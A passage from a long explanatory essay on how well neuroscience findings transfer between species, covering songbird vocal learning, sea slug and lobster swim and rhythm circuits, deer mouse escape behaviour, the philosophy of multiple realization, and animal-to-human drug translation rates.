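Dopamine and LMAN also seem to have separate functions. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, researchers trained finches to change their pitch using skin stimulation instead of sound. Destroying the dopamine axons in Area X impaired this learning but did not significantly change pitch variability. The birds apparently still explored different pitches but were less able to learn from the results.

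Dopamine in Area X signals more than error. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that brief bursts of dopamine also accompany the start of a song sequence. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at those moments, adult song gradually deteriorated. Researchers had already linked dopamine in mammals to starting well-practised actions, so this is a second point of agreement between songbirds and mammals, though a pure error signal does not explain it.

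### Useful variability, from finches to mammals

Ölveczky and colleagues ended their 2005 paper by asking whether basal ganglia circuits generally make animals explore. *Dynamic adaptation of sequential action benefits from cortico-basal ganglia-related temporal variability* (2022) reports the closest parallel in rodents. Interrupting the connection from the motor cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, made the timing of the animals' actions less variable, which gave them fewer opportunities to succeed. As in finches, damage to the circuit reduced useful variation. But this connection is an input to the basal ganglia, whereas LMAN lies on the output side.

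Mice also regulate variability selectively. In *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning*, Santos, Oliveira and colleagues rewarded mice for pressing a lever in increasingly fast sequences. The frequency of the presses became less variable with practice, while the duration of the sequences became more variable. A circuit that added the same noise to every part of a movement would not produce this pattern.

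Other evidence from rodents fits the proposal less well. Rats that had practised a movement tens of thousands of times never performed it again after losing the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, according to Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*. An adult finch, by contrast, keeps a recognisable song for weeks after losing Area X. The dorsolateral striatum seems to help produce the learned movement in rats, whereas the finch's motor pathway can produce the song mostly without Area X.

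In people, the evidence is indirect. In 2015 Sarah Pekny and colleagues gave volunteers a reaching task and told them only whether each attempt had succeeded. Healthy people varied their movements more when they succeeded less often. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons that supply the basal ganglia, increased their variability less. This is the expected result if the human basal ganglia control exploration, but the disease also damages other parts of the brain.

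Together, these studies make it likely that basal ganglia circuits influence how much mammals vary their movements. They give much less support to the stronger claim that mammals have a dedicated source of variability like LMAN.

### Gene activity in song and speech areas

Human speech is also a learned vocal skill. In 2014 Andreas Pfenning and colleagues looked for genes whose activity is unusual in both song areas and speech areas. As *Can a bird brain do phonology?* describes, they searched data from humans and all three groups of birds that learn their vocalisations (songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds), as well as from doves, quails and macaques, which do not learn theirs. Comparing learners with non-learners helps to exclude genes that are active in movement-controlling regions generally.

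In the genetic comparison, RA most resembled the larynx area of the human motor cortex, and Area X most resembled parts of the striatum that are active during speech. RA and the larynx area also share a type of connection that is unusually direct in vocal learners. LMAN was not among the strongest matches, so the comparison does little to identify its human counterpart.

One gene that distinguishes song areas encodes parvalbumin, a protein that binds calcium inside neurons. *Convergent Differential Regulation of Parvalbumin in the Brains of Vocal Learners* (Hara, Rivas and colleagues, 2012) compared song areas with the tissue beside them and found that the gene was more active in the song motor areas of birds that learn their vocalisations. The higher activity could help the bird learn, or it could help neurons control fast, precise vocal muscles whether or not the movements are learned.

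Some overlap between any two lists of genes arises by chance. If 500 of 10,000 genes were unusually active in RA and 500 of the same 10,000 were unusually active in a human speech area, the lists would share about 25 genes even if they were unrelated (500 × 500 ÷ 10,000). Only the overlap beyond that number is evidence of convergence. A tissue sample also contains many types of cell, so a gene may seem more active only because the area has more cells of the type that uses it.

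The common ancestor of humans and songbirds probably did not learn its vocalisations, so the two lineages must have acquired the shared patterns separately, though they may have drawn on the same inherited material. *Gene regulatory co-option drives birdsong neural circuit specialization* (2026) attributes the special properties of song circuits to the reuse of existing gene regulation. If human speech areas reused the same ancestral programmes, the match would partly reflect deep homology and would be weaker evidence that vocal learning requires these particular genes. The paper also notes that humans have two motor areas for the larynx, one found across primates and one only in humans, so the strength of a match may depend on which area researchers sample.

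As with the chicken and mouse neurons described earlier, similar gene activity does not establish that the matched areas do the same job.

### Lesions in circuits that match only in part

The contrast between rats and finches may arise because the lesions removed different cells. The mammalian basal ganglia have separate input and output stages. Cells in the striatum inhibit cells in the pallidum, which inhibit the thalamus. Area X in the finch contains both kinds of cell, so destroying it should release the thalamus from inhibition. Destroying only the striatum in a rat should instead leave the pallidum more active and the thalamus more inhibited. The two lesions could therefore have opposite effects even if the circuits worked identically.

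Recovery also makes lesion results harder to interpret. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult zebra finches. The birds' songs degraded and then recovered, even without LMAN. Someone who tested the birds only after recovery might have concluded that these neurons did not matter for song. The same caution applies to the slow pitch variation that returns after Area X lesions, and to any comparison between a finch tested after two weeks and a mouse tested after two hours.

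The hardest problem is knowing where to make the lesion. Researchers can look for LMAN's counterpart in mammals by its position in the loop, between the thalamus and a motor area, but several regions of the frontal cortex fit that description. If silencing one of them left a mouse's movements as variable as before, it might be the wrong region. If the movements became less variable, the region might only supply steady excitation to the motor cortex, so that losing it weakened every movement.

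The finch experiments suggest stricter tests for a mammalian counterpart of LMAN. Its neurons should fire differently on each attempt at the same movement, and briefly stimulating it should alter the movement at once. Temporarily silencing it should make the movement more regular without destroying it, and should stop the animal from learning by trial and error. A region that passed all these tests would match LMAN well in function, whatever its evolutionary origin.

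## Sea slugs, crabs and deer mice, compared by intervention

Researchers can often match single neurons between sea slug species, whereas those who silence part of a mouse's brain to test a finding from finches cannot be sure they have chosen the matching part. Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues (2022), in *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, explain that slug neurons are large and vary little in number, position, anatomy and chemistry. The same features identify a neuron across species, so researchers can manipulate it in two species and compare the results.

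Sea slugs are therefore well suited to testing the common inference that if two related animals inherited the same behaviour and the same neurons, those neurons should form the same circuit. Paul Katz, who studies slug circuits, told Medical Xpress (2017) that people would naturally assume this. There was already reason to doubt it, because octopuses and cuttlefish change different synapses in a learning centre that both inherited.

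### Two sea slugs that swim alike

*Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies from side to side. *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper* (Sakurai, 2017) describes the two swims as probably homologous, because every family in their shared group has species that swim this way.

A central pattern generator, a circuit that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input, drives each swim. In both slugs it consists of neurons in left-right pairs, and each neuron inhibits its partner on the other side, which helps the two sides fire in alternating bursts. Neither circuit has a pacemaker cell that bursts on its own, according to *Pairing cellular and synaptic dynamics into building blocks of rhythmic neural circuits*, so the rhythm has to come from how the neurons interact.

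Both circuits include a pair of neurons called Si3. In *Melibe*, other neurons generate the basic rhythm and Si3 adjusts its timing through inhibition, whereas in *Dendronotus*, Si3 belongs to the group that generates the rhythm and excites other neurons.

Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, used curare to block Si3's synapses in both species. In *Melibe*, the bursts became longer and the rhythm slowed. In *Dendronotus*, the bursting stopped. Someone who had studied only *Melibe* would have wrongly expected a slower rhythm in *Dendronotus*.

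### Artificial synapses

Curare might have disrupted the rhythm in some other way, so Sakurai and Katz replaced the blocked synapses with artificial ones. They used dynamic clamp, a technique in which a computer measures the voltage of neurons through electrodes, calculates the current that a synapse would produce, and injects that current into the receiving neuron. It repeats this continuously as the voltages change. A standard equation for the current is

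I = g × s × (V − E)

Here g is the strength of the synapse, and s rises from 0 towards 1 as the sending neuron becomes active. V is the receiving neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it. Suppose an inhibitory synapse has a strength of 10 nanosiemens and E is −80 millivolts. If the sending neuron is fully active and the receiving neuron is at −50 millivolts, the current is 10 × 1 × 30 = 300 picoamperes, which lowers the voltage. At −70 millivolts the current is 100 picoamperes, and at −80 it is zero. Like the current through a real synapse, it fades as the voltage approaches E, whereas a fixed current would keep pushing the voltage down. The experimenter can also choose which neurons to connect, and can make the connection excitatory by raising E.

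In both species, artificial Si3 synapses restored the original rhythm while curare still blocked the real ones. The loss of those synapses therefore explains curare's effect on the rhythm in each species.

Sakurai and Katz then used dynamic clamp to connect the *Dendronotus* neurons in the arrangement that generates the basic rhythm in *Melibe*. Bursting resumed, and Sakurai notes that it resembled the bursting of *Melibe* neurons in curare. If the *Dendronotus* neurons had stopped because they could not burst without Si3's usual input, new connections among them would not have restored bursting. The difference in wiring is therefore enough to explain the different effects of curare.

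The experiment does not show that wiring is the only difference between the two circuits. Rewiring *Dendronotus* supports Sakurai's description of the two mechanisms as interchangeable between the species, but only in one direction. The rewiring also produced a pattern of nerve activity that would normally drive swimming, rather than swimming itself.

The two slugs share a set of neurons and a circuit motif, inhibition between the left and right sides. Si3 plays a different role in each slug, and the sign of its effect on other neurons also differs.

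### Twenty million simulated lobster circuits

Theorists had already found that different circuits can produce the same rhythm. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. In *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues find examples at many levels. Single neurons, for example, can reach the same electrical behaviour through different combinations of properties.

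The best-known study of degenerate circuits concerns the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order. A pacemaker neuron is coupled to the PD cells, and together they inhibit LP and PY. LP and PY fire as they recover from this inhibition, and LP fires sooner than PY.

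Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with one pacemaker unit, one LP cell and one PY cell, joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, for 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Four of the synapses could each take one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could each take one of six, for 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 networks.

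| Requirement | Networks that met it | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The range came from recordings of 99 lobsters. One measure, the time from one cycle to the next, had to be between about 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a rhythm that met the stricter requirement, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these networks, and it is also weak in real animals.

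Prinz and colleagues narrowed the target further by choosing three of the successful networks and looking for others within 10% of each on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range.

The parameters can't vary independently, though. Networks with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their cells differed, so one property has to compensate for another. This makes averages misleading. Suppose a circuit works only if the strengths of two synapses multiply to about 100. One lobster has strengths of 5 and 20, and another has 20 and 5, so both circuits work. The averages are 12.5 and 12.5, which multiply to about 156, so a model built from them would fail. Tamvacakis and colleagues note that modellers face this problem with real identified neurons, which the population mean describes poorly.

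A simulation shows which circuits would work, but real animals might use only a few of them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined the conclusion that nervous systems are built with such variable parameters. Prinz and colleagues had some evidence for it, since earlier measurements in identified neurons, including crab neurons, had shown that the density of particular ion channels differs severalfold between animals, though this is far less than the variation in the model. As Prinz and colleagues acknowledge, a real circuit must also keep working when neuromodulators alter it. This requirement could rule out many of the successful networks.

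*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of a similar model and found that the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels.

Degeneracy could explain how two slugs with a common ancestor came to swim alike with different circuits. If many settings of a circuit produce the same swim, a lineage can move from one setting to another in small steps without losing the ability to swim. The lobster model makes this plausible, but nobody has traced such a path between *Melibe* and *Dendronotus*.

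### Differences that appear only after damage

Circuits can differ in this hidden way even within one species. The sea slug *Tritonia* swims away from predatory sea stars by bending its whole body up and down, and almost every animal does so reliably. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, cut a nerve tract that joins the two sides of the brain. One slug then stopped swimming, but another still made five bends, compared with six in the uninjured slug paired with it.

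The researchers measured this variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the number of bends, this ratio rose from 0.21 before the cut to 0.64 afterwards. Part of the increase comes from the smaller mean, but the spread was also significantly larger than in slugs given a sham operation.

The cause lay in the connections between two neurons, C2 and VSI. The swim requires C2 to excite VSI, and C2 contacts VSI on both sides of the brain. The near contact both excites and inhibits VSI, in proportions that differ between slugs. In an intact brain these differences do not matter, because the far contact excites VSI strongly enough. Cutting the tract removes the far contact, and a slug with strong inhibition at the near one can then no longer swim properly.

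Sakurai and colleagues confirmed this with dynamic clamp. Adding artificial inhibition from C2 to VSI made the cut impair the rhythm more, and subtracting inhibition made the cut impair it less. Neither change affected the rhythm while the tract was intact.

A lesion result from one *Tritonia* may therefore not predict the result in another, although both swam identically beforehand. Even careful observation of their normal behaviour would not have revealed the difference.

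Some apparent differences between animals are changes within one animal over time. Tamvacakis and colleagues recall that serotonin strengthened VSI's synapses in some *Tritonia* and weakened them in others. This puzzled researchers for almost six years, until they found that the effect depended on how much VSI had recently fired. In a related slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, fewer than 30% of animals swim on a given test day, but one that does not swim that day may swim on another. Researchers who tested each animal only once could mistake its current state for a fixed trait. It is still unclear whether the hidden differences in *Tritonia* are lasting or result from each slug's recent history.

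### The same midbrain region in two deer mice

The slugs produce the same behaviour with different circuits. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) studies two closely related mouse species that respond differently to the same threat. The prairie deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) lives in dense vegetation, and the oldfield mouse (*P. polionotus*) lives in open fields.

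When a dark shape loomed overhead at 72% contrast, 24 of 25 prairie deer mice ran, but only 6 of 28 oldfield mice did. Most of the rest froze. At full contrast, 25 of 27 prairie mice and 22 of 32 oldfield mice ran, so oldfield mice can escape but need a threat about twice as strong. A third species, the white-footed mouse, also ran from looming shapes, which suggests that the readiness to freeze evolved in the oldfield mouse's lineage. Freezing may be safer in the open, where a running mouse is easy to see.

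The difference does not seem to lie in the eyes, because an unpleasant rising sound made 12 of 24 prairie deer mice escape but only 1 of 19 oldfield mice. And the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that processes sights and sounds, responded to the looming shape in much the same way in both species.

In laboratory house mice, the superior colliculus passes signals to the dorsal periaqueductal grey (dPAG), whose neurons start the escape. Baier and colleagues found signs of the same arrangement in the prairie deer mouse. The correlation between dPAG activity and running speed during spontaneous escapes was 0.50 in this species, compared with 0.02 in the oldfield mouse.

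The researchers also used a virus to make dPAG neurons sensitive to light. When they switched on the light, prairie deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice to slow down. When they silenced dPAG neurons with a drug in other animals, prairie deer mice still escaped, but later than usual, at about the same time as oldfield mice. Both species therefore probably have a second neural pathway for escape that bypasses the dPAG, and the oldfield mouse seems to rely on it more.

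The light activates many neurons at once, and neurons for freezing and escape are intermingled in this part of the brain, so the opposite effects could partly reflect a different mix of activated cells in each species. This is less likely to explain the whole difference, because silencing the cells removed the prairie deer mouse's early escapes, and that experiment didn't involve activating cells artificially.

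The dPAG has similar proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in both species, and its cells are about equally excitable. Baier and colleagues suggest that stronger inhibitory input holds back the escape neurons in the oldfield mouse, though they have not identified that input or ruled out further changes downstream. Hopi Hoekstra, who co-led the study, presents the result in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* (2025) as an example of natural selection adjusting an existing circuit instead of building a new one.

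A finding about the house mouse's dPAG thus holds in the prairie deer mouse but largely fails in the oldfield mouse. The two deer mice are close relatives, and the house mouse is equally distant from both, so we could not have predicted from kinship where the finding would hold, and habitat would have been a better guide.

### Different mechanisms, or one described too finely?

Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s under the name "multiple realization", the idea that relevantly different physical systems can have the same mental state or process. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies in bees.

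Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 to attack the identity theory, the view that a type of mental state such as pain is a type of brain state, just as water is H₂O. If a mammal and an octopus can both be in pain though their brains have little in common, pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) trace much of the argument's appeal to a comparison with computers, since the same word processor can run on different hardware. If Putnam was right, researchers should expect findings about what a brain does to transfer much further than findings about how its circuits do it.

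Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that the argument describes minds in less detail than brains. Humans and octopuses are both hungry only in the broad sense that both look for food. They look for different foods in different ways, so a more detailed description would distinguish their hunger as well as their brains. A less detailed description of their brains might put those in the same category too. Bechtel and Mundale point out that neuroscientists already describe brains broadly enough to compare them across species. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of 55 species with a single numbering system, and researchers have since used lesions in monkeys to work out how human vision is organised.

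*Testing Multiple Readability* objects that this is the wrong kind of evidence, because related animals may have inherited their similar brain areas. It argues that only traits that evolved independently can show whether a function could have a different physical basis. This objection weakens the case from Brodmann's maps but not the case from the sea slugs. Shared ancestry makes similar circuits more likely, so finding different ones in close relatives is stronger evidence that a function can have more than one physical basis.

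Bechtel and Mundale could still answer that the slugs' circuits are the same when described at the right level of detail. In a coarse description, both slugs alternate between left and right using neurons that inhibit their partners. The circuits differ in their finer details, but so does the slugs' behaviour, because curare slows one rhythm and stops the other. The second half of this answer relies on a drug that slugs do not normally encounter. If responses to every possible drug or injury count as part of a circuit's function, no two different circuits could ever have the same function, and multiple realization becomes impossible by definition. Even two *Tritonia* with different synapses would then not share the function of swimming.

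Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test for multiple realization in a 2016 book, which Levin (2016) reviews in *The Multiple Realization Book*. When one science groups two things together and another separates them, they are a case of multiple realization only if the features that separate them also help explain why they belong together. The difference must also be more than ordinary variation within the group. In Polger and Shapiro's example, corkscrews that pull the cork with one hinged lever and those that use two are different realizations, because the levers are how a corkscrew does its job. Steel and aluminium corkscrews are not different realizations, because either kind of lever can be made of either metal.

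*Melibe* and *Dendronotus* appear to pass this test. Curare and the artificial synapses showed that Si3's connections help produce the rhythm in both slugs, and an inhibitory connection that adjusts a rhythm differs in kind from an excitatory one that sustains it. The lobster networks are a weaker case. Their synapses also help produce the rhythm, but most of the differences are in strength within a single wiring plan, with no obvious boundary between one kind of network and another.

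Whether the deer mice are a case of multiple realization depends on how the behaviour is described. If it is escape in general, prairie deer mice use the dPAG for it and oldfield mice mostly do not, which looks like multiple realization. But if it is quick escape from a moderate threat, only prairie deer mice do it reliably, so the two species have no shared behaviour to realize differently.

Polger and Shapiro often favour this second kind of answer. Memory occurs in sea slugs, mice and humans, whose brains differ greatly, but they respond that "memory" names several psychological processes. Levin finds this reasonable in many cases but worries that their view may make identity too easy to establish. When surgeons redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, the ferrets could still see to some extent. Polger and Shapiro argue that this is not multiple realization, because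 these ferrets saw worse than normal ones and their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex to about the degree that they could see. Levin asks whether a resemblance in structure is enough to make two areas the same physical kind.

Appealing to computation does not settle the matter either. Polger and Shapiro noted in 2023 that a description can leave out physical detail even if what it describes is not multiply realized. Physicists ignore most properties of a ball when they calculate how it rolls down a slope, but that doesn't show that rolling has many realizations. Similarly, one equation fits both a fly's motion detector and a mouse's, but establishing that they are two realizations of one process takes evidence about how each circuit produces the result.

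Bechtel and Mundale also argue that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect. *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) criticizes philosophers for ignoring the purposes for which scientists classify brain states. A neuroscientist carrying a finding between species usually wants to predict the effect of an intervention, and that purpose determines how detailed the description must be. To predict that a *Dendronotus* neuron will fall silent while its partner on the other side fires, it is enough to know that the two inhibit each other, as they do in *Melibe*, but to predict what curare will do, one has to know what Si3 connects to, and for that purpose the two slugs have different mechanisms.

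## How often findings in mice hold in people

The comparisons in the earlier sections were chosen because they are instructive, so they do not show how often a finding in one species holds in another. The closest thing to a success rate comes from medicine, where researchers have counted how many treatments go from animal tests to patients.

### Counting treatments

Several of these counts concern stroke. In the most common kind, a clot blocks an artery and part of the brain dies for lack of blood. Experimenters imitate this by blocking an artery in a rat or mouse. They give the animal a drug and measure how much brain tissue dies.

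O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, reviewed work published between 1957 and 2003. Researchers had tested 912 of the 1,026 treatments only in animal models, 97 in both animals and people, and 17 only in people. In total, 114 treatments, or about 11%, had been tested in people.

Animal tests do not appear to have selected the most effective drugs for trials in patients. In animals, the drugs that reached patients reduced the volume of dead tissue by an average of 31%, compared with 24% for the drugs that never left the laboratory, and the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors tried 114 drugs in stroke patients, 42% of them before anyone had reported testing them in an animal model of stroke, so any failures among that 42% did not contradict an earlier animal result.

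Drugs meant to protect the brain from stroke damage have a poor record in large trials. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 large trials of 34 such drugs. In 43 trials the drug made no significant difference, and in two the control group did better. The only favourable trial tested NXY-059, and a larger trial later contradicted its result.

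In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) used 122 systematic reviews to identify 367 treatments for 54 diseases across many fields of medicine, then traced how far each had progressed. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and 5% had been approved. None of the 16 mental health treatments had been approved. The true rates may be lower, because researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where some treatments have already succeeded.

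A newer count looks worse. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of acute injury in small animals, mostly rats and mice. One in five studies led to human trials of the treatment. There was enough trial data to classify 83 drugs, and only three (3.6%) had won approval as the first of their kind for the injury modelled in the animals.

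The 3.6% and the 5% are not comparable, however. Ineichen and colleagues started from treatments tested in animals, while Entwistle and colleagues started from drugs that already had human data. Counting only the treatments that reached people raises the 5% to about 10% (5 ÷ 50). Entwistle and colleagues also set a stricter standard, which did not count as successes another 29 drugs that were approved for a different condition.

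### How often the results agree

Ineichen and colleagues also compared animal and human results directly, for 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Results were positive in 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomized trials. The researchers report 86% concordance between animal and clinical studies, which sounds as though the two agreed 86% of the time.

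The figure is a ratio. For each treatment, the researchers divided the share of clinical studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive, then pooled the results. Suppose one drug succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of clinical studies, a ratio of 0.5, and another succeeds in 40% of animal studies and 80% of clinical studies, a ratio of 2. On the logarithmic scale normally used to average ratios, these average to 1, or 100% concordance, even though the animal studies were misleading about both drugs.

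Case-by-case comparisons are rarer. *Animal to human translation*, a review of 121 publications, describes one by Perel and colleagues, who compared the effects of six treatments in animals and people. The results agreed for three, but six treatments are too few to estimate the rate of agreement reliably.

What counts as agreement is also debatable. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) give the example of amino acid supplements in pregnancy, which lowered blood pressure by about 24 millimetres of mercury in animals and 4 in women. The direction is the same, but the effect in animals is more than five times as large. They tested nine statistical measures of success on simulated studies and found that none was best in all conditions. They add that any such measure is narrower than biological translation,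 which concerns the mechanisms that link animals and humans.

### Why a treatment can fail when the mechanism is shared

Success rates would be low even if mice were perfect models. Suppose 20 out of 100 drugs protect the mouse brain, and the same 20 protect the human brain. If each mouse study is so small that it has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, four of the 20 drugs will give a positive result. If studies of useless drugs give a false positive 5% of the time, four of the other 80 will too. Half of the eight promising drugs will then fail in people because they never worked in mice.

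Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) report in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* that selective publication overstates how well treatments work in animal models of stroke by 30%. Weak methods also inflate results. Only 18% of the studies that Entwistle and colleagues reviewed described an adequate way of randomly assigning animals to groups. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* reports that stroke experiments overestimated a drug's effect by 13% when staff knew which animals had received it.

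Even a real effect may depend on conditions that doctors cannot reproduce. Ineichen and colleagues note that experimenters often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. A drug that must act within ten minutes would fail in those patients even if their cells responded as the animals' cells did.

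Even when the mechanism behind a drug's benefit carries over from animals to people, the safety findings may not. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, worked well in both, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents.

Companies also abandon drugs because of cost, manufacturing problems or poor commercial prospects. In *The 5% Problem*, a review of 86 works that cite the 5% figure, Sueur (2026) accepts that such failures are not evidence against animal models. Sueur, who favours replacing animals with other methods, argues that failures due to toxicity or lack of benefit still count, because the animals had indicated otherwise. That is reasonable when deciding whether to test a drug on animals, but a drug's damage to the human liver is not evidence for or against two brains sharing a mechanism.

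Successes can also mislead. The standard clot-dissolving drug for stroke, t-PA, can reopen a blocked artery in both rats and people. This shows that their clots are alike, but it is little evidence that their neurons die in the same way and no evidence that their circuits match.

### Mouse and human cortex, cell by cell

Comparing the cells themselves avoids most of these complications. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019) sequenced RNA from 15,928 cell nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain, of eight people. They sorted the nuclei into 75 cell types, 69 of them neurons, and used software to match these with cells from two areas of mouse cortex.

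Most cell types matched between humans and mice, though often only as groups. Only seven of the 37 matched categories paired a single human type with a single mouse type. Three rare mouse types had no human match, probably because the human sample contained too few of the relevant cells.

Gene activity often differed between mice and people within the matched categories. Of 14,553 genes that both species have, 67% differed more than tenfold in at least one category. That figure overstates the contrast, because a gene counted if it differed in any one of 37 categories. In two categories that the researchers describe as well conserved overall, 18% and 14% of genes differed more than tenfold.

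Some of the largest differences were in genes for drug targets. Six of the nine serotonin receptor genes examined were among the most divergent tenth of all genes. One of them, HTR3A, is a standard marker for a major group of inhibitory neurons in mice. These neurons have a clear counterpart in humans, but the human neurons do not use the gene. A drug that changed a mouse's behaviour by acting on this receptor in those neurons could not work the same way in a person.

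The proportions of cell types also differed. Neurons that send signals from the cortex to lower parts of the brain make up about 20% of the excitatory neurons in layer 5 in mice but only about 1% in humans. The human cortex is about 1,200 times as large as the mouse's, but the regions these neurons contact are only about 60 times as large. Hodge and colleagues suggest that this explains the neurons' smaller share in humans.

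The samples were not well matched, because the human tissue came from the temporal lobe of adults aged 24 to 66, while the mouse tissue came from visual and premotor areas of young animals. Hodge and colleagues reply that gene activity differs much less between areas of the mouse cortex than between the two species. A later study, *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse*, avoided the mismatch of areas by sampling the motor cortex in every species. It analysed more than 450,000 nuclei and aligned them into 45 types. For each broad class of neuron, humans shared on average 39% of the marker genes with marmosets, which are small monkeys, but only 27% with mice.

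*A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* reports that differences between species tend to appear in the finest subdivisions of cell types. A mouse finding about a broad class of cortical neurons is therefore more likely to apply to humans than one about a narrow subtype. The genes that distinguish one cell type from another also diverged the most between species. This complicates the work of drug developers, who may want a target found in only one cell type.

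A cell type can be recognisable in both mice and humans and still differ greatly between them. *Conserved Cell-Type-Specific Transcriptomic Networks and Regulatory Programs Underlie Alcohol Dependence*, a 2026 comparison of the prefrontal cortex, easily matched the main kinds of non-neuronal cell between the two species but found four groups of neurons only in mice. Yet in Hodge and colleagues' data, non-neuronal cells had the most divergent gene activity. They are easy to match partly because there are few kinds of them, and a match does not guarantee that they respond to a drug in the same way.

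None of these studies traced synapses. Fang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse*, came closer by measuring the activity of 4,000 genes in intact slices, where they could see which cells were next to each other. The layers were arranged similarly in both species, but the contacts between cell bodies differed. Neighbouring cells do not necessarily form synapses, so the similarity in layers does not show how similar the wiring is.

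### Misleading rodents or poor methods

These differences are a specific reason to expect some findings in mice to fail in people, but they don't show how many will. Some researchers think differences between species account for most failures. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* argues that better-run animal studies would not solve the problem, and *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* (2016) cites the poor record of inbred laboratory rodents as part of its case in the wider debate over model organisms.

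Stroke research seems to support this view. In 1999 a group of academic and industry researchers issued guidelines for testing stroke drugs in animals. According to *Translational Block in Stroke*, later clinical trials that relied on the guidelines were no more successful. The stroke drug NXY-059 had even met all ten criteria that O'Collins and colleagues derived from them.

But those ten criteria concern how widely researchers tested a drug, such as across species, sexes and doses. O'Collins and colleagues deliberately left out whether each experiment was randomized and blinded. The failure of NXY-059 therefore shows that broad testing is not enough, but not that rigorous testing would fail too. *Translational Block in Stroke* also reports that few laboratories truly comply with reporting standards for animal research, so the effect of better methods remains largely untested.

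Sueur also points out that effects shrink when researchers make animal studies more rigorous, and takes this as a sign that the problem lies in the animals. Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies*, likewise note that experiments run in several laboratories tend to find smaller effects than those run in one, and often find none. However, poor methods would also explain the shrinkage, because removing a bias that inflates results makes them smaller. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether the effects that survive rigorous testing hold in people more often.

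Ineichen and colleagues lean towards blaming weak design in both animal studies and early human trials, which would explain why drugs can look promising in both and then fail in larger trials. Weak design cannot explain every failure, since better randomization would not have revealed natalizumab's side effect in an animal that does not carry the virus that causes it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare drugs that pass rigorous animal tests with drugs that fail them, using equally rigorous human trials with matched timing and doses. If the drugs that passed did much better in people, poor methods would explain much of the past record, whereas if both groups did equally badly, species differences would be the more likely cause. Doctors could hardly justify giving patients drugs that had just failed in animals, but researchers could instead take drugs that already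 have good human data and retest them in animals. Measuring whether each drug reached its target in patients and had the expected first effect would also help. If it did and the patients still got no better, the mechanism probably differs at a later stage.

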